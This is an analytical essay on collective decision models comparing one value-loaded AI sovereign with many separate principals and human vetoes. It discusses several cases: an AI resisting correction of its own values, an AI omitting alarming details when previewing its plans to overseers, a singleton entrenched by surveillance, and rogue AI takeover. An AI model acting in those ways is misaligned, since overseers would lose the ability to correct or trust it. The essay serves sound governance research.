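Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, work out what preferences an organization appears to have when its members' preferences differ. Economists usually treat a firm as having one set of preferences, and some marketing researchers have assumed that the preferences of a group, such as a family choosing a holiday, are an average of its members' preferences. Csaszar and Eklund show that neither unanimity nor polyarchy produces an average.

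They give each member a utility u(x) for a project with outcome x. The member approves if the utility plus a random error is above zero, which happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)). They combine these probabilities using the formulas for unanimity and polyarchy, and then ask what utility a single person would need to have to behave in the same way. For two members, the result is close to

- the smallest of uA, uB and uA + uB under unanimity;
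- the largest of uA, uB and uA + uB under polyarchy.

The sum matters when the members agree. If both dislike a project, unanimity rejects it more firmly than either member would alone. If both like it, polyarchy accepts it more readily than either would alone.

In their example, A has utility 5 + x and B has utility −5 + 3x. They consider a bet that pays 10 or loses 10 with equal probability. Each member alone would be indifferent between this bet and a certain payment of zero. But the organization's combined utility makes the bet equivalent to a certain loss of 2.5 under unanimity and a certain gain of 4.4 under polyarchy. The organization would accept the bet only if the chance of winning were at least 73% under unanimity or 11% under polyarchy.

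These figures depend on how the organization evaluates the bet. Csaszar and Eklund apply the combined utility to the win and the loss separately and then take the average. If the members instead voted on the bet itself, A would favour it when the chance of winning was above 25% and B when it was above 58%. The organization would then use B's threshold under unanimity and A's under polyarchy, instead of going beyond both. The gap between the rules would still be large, but the example does not show that a committee voting on whole gambles will be more cautious than its most cautious member.

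Csaszar and Eklund also consider members who want opposite things, such as a university department in which one group prefers to hire theorists and the other empiricists. Under unanimity, candidates in the middle have the best chance, but they still get an offer only about 20% of the time. Under polyarchy, candidates at either extreme do best because one group is keen on them. By the paper's formulas, even the least favoured candidate has about a 63% chance of an offer.

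This analysis describes how a rule combines differing preferences, not whether the result is fair. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining preferences can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Csaszar and Eklund argue that his theorem is not an obstacle to their work, because they only describe the methods organizations actually use.

### A rite that some find sacred and others cruel

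Suppose two of the island's five states hold a yearly rite in which a priest kills a bull with a knife, without stunning it first. They consider the rite sacred, and the other three consider it cruel. The island is deciding whether to have a single law on the matter.

The states may disagree partly about facts, such as how long the bull remains conscious, and a veterinary study could reduce that disagreement. But suppose they have all read the study and still disagree.

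If there is a common standard, the vote is evidence about it, but not strong evidence. Suppose each state has a 70% chance of judging such questions correctly, independently of the others, and the rite was equally likely beforehand to be right or wrong. After a three-to-two vote against the rite, the probability that it is wrong is 70%, the same as if only one state had voted and had opposed it. If the two states in favour inherited their view from the same religion, their votes should count as one, and the probability rises to 84%. If instead the three opponents share a tradition, the probability falls to 30%. Voting again next year would add no evidence, since all five would vote the same way.

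If there is no common standard, the vote shows only which side has more support. A majority would ban the rite. Under a rule of unanimity, the result would depend on the law's default, and neither default is neutral. The rite would be banned if the law forbids whatever the states have not all approved, and allowed if the law permits whatever they have not all condemned.

The two states that hold the rite might try to bargain by stunning the bull first, or by giving up part of their fishing quota in return for being left alone. This could succeed if the other three see the cruelty as a harm that something else can outweigh, but it will fail if they see the quota as a bribe to look away. The bull has no part in the bargain, so its suffering counts only as far as some state cares about it. Someone who thinks animals matter in their own right will reject a settlement on those terms, even if all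 five states sign it.

For the two states, letting each state make its own law is the obvious compromise, because they regard their worship as their own affair. The other three think that a bull suffers just as much on the far side of a border, so they see a neighbour's rite as a harm they have failed to prevent, much like a neighbour's release of an insect that crosses into their fields. In the models, whether a decision binds everyone or only the decider's own share is fixed in advance, but here it is part of what the states disagree about.

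## One value-loaded AI compared with many separate principals

Suppose the island's five states stop arguing about the rite and the dam and hand these and all other questions to one value-loaded AI. It would decide how much a bull's pain counts, whether the states may differ on this, and which projects go ahead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI of this kind a sovereign. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog post about a chapter of his book of the same name, quotes his definition of a sovereign as a system with "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world". He contrasts it with an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign need not be supreme, so an AI with an ordinary office job would count as one, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the same chapter. The island's AI would also be a singleton,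 which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with one decision-maker at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its position.

Nobody seems to have applied Sah and Stiglitz's models to the choice between one value-loaded AI and many separate principals. The nearest work is on panels and firms: Li and Hai studied committees of language models, Berger and colleagues combined people with a machine, and Csaszar and Eklund suggest treating an AI as another member of an organization, with its own preferences and pattern of errors. On the political side, Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* draws on Aristotle instead, and describes a single well-aligned AI as a philosopher king and a badly aligned one as a tyrant. Any conclusion about this choice drawn from Sah and Stiglitz's models is therefore an inference, and it holds only where the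 models' assumptions hold.

### One AI is one screen

An AI that decides alone is a single screen, like the single agency in Sah and Stiglitz's introduction. All the authority sits at the top, but the arrangement lacks the several vetoes that make a hierarchy cautious. If the AI judged no better than the example's managers, it would accept 30% of bad projects, while a hierarchy of five would accept 0.2%. How cautious it was would depend entirely on its own standard for accepting projects.

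In 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered a special forces unit, the Alpha Group, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, use the episode to argue that AIs' behavior will matter once they do such jobs. The number of different AIs doing them will matter too. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, each of whom would obey with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All ten would obey only 11% of the time. If one AI model commanded all ten units and would obey with the same probability, the coup would go ahead 80% of the time. Real commanders' decisions aren't independent, because they watch one another, but ten instances of one model would probably behave much more alike.

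The number of AIs is a poor guide to the number of deciders. A million obedient genies that take orders from one person still provide only one screen on questions of value. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom doubts that genies are obviously safer than sovereigns, partly because a genie depends on a single human.

### Copies, panels and vetoes

An AI that approves 95% of good projects and 10% of bad ones could consult copies of itself and accept a project only if five copies all approve it. If their errors were independent, the five would accept one in 100,000 bad projects. If they all give the same verdict 90% of the time, as in the copying model, they would accept 9% of bad projects, almost as many as one copy would. Even 9% may be too low, because Li and Hai found a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated answers from one model. Giving the copies different evidence or roles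 might make their factual errors less correlated, but they would still have the same values.

The AI might instead contain a panel of moral views (for example, one that counts only happiness, one that protects rights and one that respects tradition) and act only when most of them favor the action. If the views err independently, the panel works as a real committee on questions of value. But somebody chose the views and taught the AI what each of them implies. If there is a 5% chance that this step made all of them wrong in the same way, adding more views cannot bring the error rate below 5%. The AI also applies every view to the same set of forecasts, so on matters of fact the panel is a single screen.

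A human veto does add a screen. Suppose every project the AI approves also needs approval from a person as skilled as the example's managers. Together they accept 76% of good projects and 3% of bad ones. With half the projects good and equal stakes, they gain 0.365 per project, compared with 0.425 for the AI alone, so the veto reduces the average gain by 0.06. The veto becomes valuable if the AI's values are wrong. Suppose the AI then approves 50% of good projects and 90% of bad ones. Alone, it would lose 0.20 per project. With the veto, the pair accepts 40% of good projects and 27% of bad ones, and gains 0.065 per project.

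This assumes that the person can recognize a bad project when the AI presents it, which *Superintelligence 15* gives a reason to doubt. To preview its plans, an AI has to compress a large and complicated future into a short conversation. If it is wrong about human values without knowing it, it won't suspect that certain details would horrify people, so it will leave them out. If the person approves 95% of both the good and the bad projects the AI puts forward, the pair loses 0.19 per project when the AI's values are wrong, almost as much as the AI would lose alone.

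Adding other kinds of oversight may not help. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines six conditions that people normally expect an authority to meet, including that they can hold it to account, contest its decisions and shut it down. With a central bank or a constitutional court, these work as separate checks. Rost argues that they would weaken together under a superintelligent authority, because each depends on people being able to follow what the authority is doing. If each check is treated as a screen with a veto, the screens' errors would be correlated. The argument is conceptual, and no institution has tested it yet.

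A veto also can't recover good projects that the AI turns down before anyone else sees them. For that, people would need the power to approve projects themselves. Csaszar and Eklund distinguish an AI that acts as a gatekeeper, whose approval is necessary, from one that acts as a spotter, whose approval is enough. With the person and the AI above, the choice matters most when the AI's values are wrong. Beside a competent human, such an AI lets through 27% of bad projects as a gatekeeper and 93% as a spotter. Csaszar and Eklund conclude that a firm has to choose an AI's values and role together, and should observe the AI's behaviour to check what it is really pursuing.

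### One model for everybody

The opposite mistake is to count one screen as many. Suppose the five states keep their independence, but each lets the same value-loaded AI decide on its behalf. A bad project that the AI would approve 10% of the time harms all five states 10% of the time. If they used five AIs with independent errors, the average harm would be the same, but all five states would be harmed together only one time in 100,000.

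The philosopher William MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that society is handing more and more decisions to AIs with a lot of discretion, and that a handful of companies decide how the AIs use it. MacAskill and Davidson add that these companies may copy one another, and that there may be only one leading company at the crucial time. Firms that build products on the leader's model could offer customers a choice of characters, but only within the range the leader allows.

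It matters whether the shared model is obedient. If it only forecasts what a dam would do, an error in the forecast reaches every state, but each state still applies its own standard to the result. If the model has its own values, those also influence every decision. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, supports some such values in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*. The paper argues that AIs should act for the benefit of society without waiting for instructions, and discusses the worry that companies would use this to impose their own values.

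MacAskill and Davidson describe an AI that manages a company's logistics and notices that a member of a doomsday cult is ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment. An AI that does only its assigned job would ignore the pattern, while one that acts as a good citizen would alert the authorities. In a widely used model, this disposition adds the same extra veto to a vast number of projects at once. That veto is very useful against bioweapons, but it would do widespread harm if the disposition were mistaken.

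### Rejections that nobody can reverse

When Xerox's competitors failed to see a market in photocopying, Xerox could still go ahead. If a supreme AI rejects a good idea, no competitor can pursue it instead. An AI with a pG of 0.95 would permanently lose one good project in twenty, whereas five firms run by the example's managers would lose about one in 3,000. The AI with the wrong values described above would lose half of the good projects.

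A single AI could instead try each idea in one state before deciding for the rest. Bostrom also stresses that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could discreetly enforce a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons, and leave everything else to people. Most projects would then have many possible deciders, and the AI would screen only a few kinds. But people would decide only as long as the AI let them. Sah and Stiglitz saw the same difficulty with a superior who promises to stay out of subordinates' decisions.

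Finality also helps when a project binds everyone and nobody can undo it, because it rules out the unilateralist's curse. If twenty principals each had a separate AI with a pB of 0.10, at least one AI would approve a bad project 88% of the time, compared with 10% if one such AI decided for all of them.

The most harmful rejection may be of a proposal to correct the AI's own values. The AI would judge that proposal, like any other project, by the values it already has, so if those are wrong, the correction will look like a mistake. Bostrom lists what usually limits the damage when a single state goes bad: rivals overtake it, neighbours intervene, its people emigrate, and better-run countries inspire reform or revolution. None of these would work in a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

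### Values that judge every project

Like any decider, an AI with a mistaken standard will repeat its error, but only in decisions where that standard matters. An AI that gave no weight to old villages might still choose the best way to teach reading. But the wider an AI's mandate, the more decisions a given flaw will affect. Separate principals each repeat their mistakes in fewer decisions, and their mistakes may differ.

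The flaw may be subtle. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people with very different philosophies agree today on the value of health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may end once technology lets people pursue a particular idea of the good to its limit. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants people to get what they prefer would both cure malaria. Later, the first might aim to create minds in permanent bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a terrible waste. An AI could therefore agree with nearly everyone for years before the flaw in its values made any difference.

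*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog post, uses "AI monotheism" to mean a future with a single supreme AI, and argues that the AI's designers would have to get its values right at the first attempt. With many AIs of similar power, designers could learn from the faults of the first and do better with the second and third. According to the post, alignment researchers in 2015 probably could not have aligned GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors, whereas a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well. However, a single AI that people could replace would also give them more than one attempt, so the argument supports keeping AIs correctable rather than having many of them.

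### If the AI judges better

An advocate of the single AI can agree with all of this and still argue that one excellent judge is better than several mediocre ones. A majority vote of five of the example's managers accepts 94.2% of good projects and 16.3% of bad ones, while the AI accepts 95% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. The AI makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is better regardless of the mix of projects or the stakes. It also needs one review per project instead of up to five.

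If there is a 5% chance that the AI's values are wrong, and wrong values would lead it to accept 50% of good projects and 90% of bad ones, then on average it accepts 92.8% of good projects and 14.0% of bad ones. With half the projects good and equal stakes, the AI is worth 0.394 per project and the managers are worth 0.390. The AI stays ahead as long as the chance of wrong values is below about 5.7%.

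The AI's errors, however, are correlated, because all its decisions depend on the same values. Over 1,000 projects, the AI gains about 425 if its values are right and loses about 200 if they are wrong. The managers gain about 390, and luck will seldom change that total by more than 40. Out of 500 bad projects, the managers accept about 82, while the AI accepts about 50 if its values are right and about 450 if they are wrong.

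The comparison favors the managers by assuming that their values are always right. It also understates the case for plurality, because anyone who can build one such AI can presumably build three. The next table corrects both problems. Every decider now has a 5% chance of wrong values, with the same effect as before, and every group decides by majority.

| Who decides | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Average value per project | Chance that most deciders have wrong values |
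|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 92.8% | 14.0% | 0.394 | 5% |
| Five managers, separate value errors | 93.0% | 20.5% | 0.362 | 0.1% |
| Three AIs, shared values | 96.8% | 7.5% | 0.446 | 5% |
| Three AIs, separate value errors | 98.5% | 5.3% | 0.466 | 0.7% |

The AIs in this table make independent factual errors. Three AIs with the same values do much better on average than one, because they correct one another's factual mistakes. But they are as likely as a single AI to have the wrong values, and when they do, they accept 97% of bad projects, compared with 90% for a single AI. Giving the three AIs separate values improves the average only a little further, but it cuts the chance of a general failure from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 140.

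The choice between one AI and five managers then depends mainly on whether losses simply add up. If they do, the AI is better because its average loss is slightly lower. But if the island could survive 100 bad projects but not 400, the AI's 5% chance of 450 bad projects outweighs that advantage.

The comparison also depends on whether people can notice the failure and end it. Suppose they recognize after 100 projects that an AI's values are wrong, and replace it with one whose values are right. Over 1,000 projects, they would gain about 362 in the bad case instead of losing 200, and the average gain would rise from 394 to 422. A replaceable AI would do better than the managers on average and nearly as well in its worst case.

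But people may not notice a bad value, since there is no measure like a firm's sales figures to reveal it. Other deciders with their own standards could at least show that something was in dispute, but under a single AI they would make no decisions to compare with the AI's. Nobody knows how likely wrong values are, so the 5% is only an illustration. Doubling it would reduce the AI's average to 0.36.

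### What a second opinion costs

AI may also make judgments much cheaper, and low review costs favour more screens. In the table, going from one AI to three with separate value errors adds 0.072 per project. Even if all three review everything, the two extra reviews are worthwhile if each costs less than 3.6% of what a good project earns. A fourth and fifth AI would together add another 0.021, which is worthwhile if each review costs less than about 1.1%. If a good project earns $1 million, that is $11,000, and an AI's review would presumably cost far less. Berger and colleagues also argue that adding a machine gives some of the benefits of a larger committee at a lower cost than adding people.

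None of this applies to copies of the same model, which are cheap. Once a company has trained a model, it can run another instance for very little, whereas a second model with different data, designers and values means paying for training again. Even then the errors overlap, with correlations of about 0.6 between models from different families. An organization that saves money through cheap reviews should therefore spend the savings on making its judges different from one another.

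Human judgment will stay slow and scarce. *Superintelligence 15* warns that AIs that must wait for human consent may lose out to AIs that don't, especially if the consent mostly serves to prevent rare disasters. That would pressure companies and states to drop human consent, the veto whose errors are most likely to differ from an AI's.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Separate checks on facts | Separate checks on values | Can others try a rejected project? | If the AI's values are wrong |
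|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value-loaded AI | None | None | No | Every decision the error touches goes wrong |
| One AI and its copies | Few | None | No | The copies agree with the error |
| One AI with a panel of moral views | None | Several, unless the design distorts them all | No | Sound views can outvote a mistaken one |
| One AI with a human veto | One, if people can follow the AI | One, on the same condition | Only if people can also approve projects | People stop some bad projects but lose good ones |
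| Many principals, one value-loaded model | Few | Few | Yes, but most will reject it too | Most principals go wrong together |
| Many principals, one obedient model | Few | Many | Yes | The principals' own values decide |
| Many principals, different AIs | Several | Several | Yes | Others carry on, unless the project binds everyone |

### The case for one AI

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it can solve coordination problems. Independent powers may be unable to stop an arms race that none of them wants, or a race to colonize space that burns up the resources they are competing for. A single decider does best in cases like these, where everyone shares the stakes and one reckless principal can commit all the others.

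By Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Coordination therefore requires a common decision on some projects, which a treaty with inspectors might provide, but it doesn't require one AI to decide everything by its own values. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but his note doesn't advocate one. He said that it could be good, bad or neutral, and warned that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket".

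Another argument is that well-informed and careful thinkers would all eventually reach the same values. If so, it hardly matters who decides, provided they think long enough. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that a surprising number of its draft readers believed that even a global dictatorship would then have a good chance of creating an excellent future. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

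Forethought doubts that people would converge. If there is a moral truth, it may be so strange that people who discover it decline to act on it. If there isn't, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Even people who start close together may end up far apart if they reflect for long enough. An advocate of the single AI could reply that only the AI has to find the right values. That works if there is a moral truth and the AI cares about it. Otherwise, the AI's conclusions will depend on the starting point its designers gave it.

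A third argument concerns competition. AIs that spend part of their resources on helping people may grow more slowly than AIs that spend everything on growth. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* warns that even if most AIs start out well aligned, this pressure could change them or replace them with others. The models treat the errors of separate deciders as fixed. If competition pushes all the deciders the same way, value errors that were independent at first will become correlated, and having many deciders will lose much of its advantage. Bostrom notes that a good singleton could prevent this by changing what competition rewards.

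### The case for many

*Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* describes a growing body of research that has shifted from the idea of one superintelligence to that of many interacting systems. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give this view a philosophical basis. They reject the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They think societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise rather than through shared values.

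They propose that AIs should have information about the setting they are used in, that communities should be able to adapt them to local norms, that feedback should keep changing them, and that several overlapping bodies, from users and app developers to regulators, should have authority over them. A regulator that can overrule a developer works in series with it, while two communities that set different rules work in parallel, so this arrangement isn't a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense.

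Leibo and colleagues argue that a single AI that imposed one group's ethics would provoke resistance and conflict, and that the greatest danger is any one power, human or machine, coming to dominate the rest. They do not argue that many judges make fewer errors. That argument requires a standard that all the judges are trying to meet, and they decline to assume one.

They also say that a system that has to suit every setting will be bland, too dull for a comedy writer and too vague for an expert. This is a weaker argument for many AIs, because one model that knew its setting might serve both. That model would still have many principals, though, and its errors would reach all of them.

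Forethought, by contrast, argues for plurality while accepting that some values may be correct. Even if only a few people hold those values, they may still get most of what they want through trade. In one of Forethought's examples, most people would be content to turn the Milky Way into a pleasant utopia, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where. If the minority took the distant galaxies, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. A single decider who shared the majority's values might never think of this trade, and a majority vote might forbid it.

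Powers that can trade can also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torment them unless those who do care give in to a demand. Forethought thinks that if even a few threats were carried out, they could destroy much of the value of a future with many powers, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many people should hold power. In its main model, a few people want to use distant resources for the best possible purpose, a few rivals want the same resources for something else, and everyone else is satisfied with what is nearby. If a share p of people belong to the first group and a share q are rivals, and N people hold power, the first group can expect to control this share of the distant resources:

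p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

There is almost no chance that a single powerholder will come from the first group. Adding powerholders raises the chance that at least one will, until further additions make no difference. Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything. The table is based on Forethought's example, in which each of the first two groups makes up one person in 10,000, and on an assumed rate of one destroyer per 100,000 people.

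| People in power | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

The model combines both kinds of stake, because the rare good person controls only a share of the resources while the destroyer affects everyone. How many people should hold power therefore depends on whether one person can ruin things for everyone else. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* makes a similar point about AIs. If attack is much easier than defence, one rogue AI may be able to take over, but if defence is at least as easy, the other AIs can contain it, much as a society contains its criminals.

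Forethought considers it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage. It weighs this against the benefits of diversity and estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, but warns that the result depends heavily on guesses about how common each type of person is. It also assumes that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random from around the world. Members of a small group that seized power would probably be much more alike, since they might all have worked for the same AI company, so ten of them might be little better than one.
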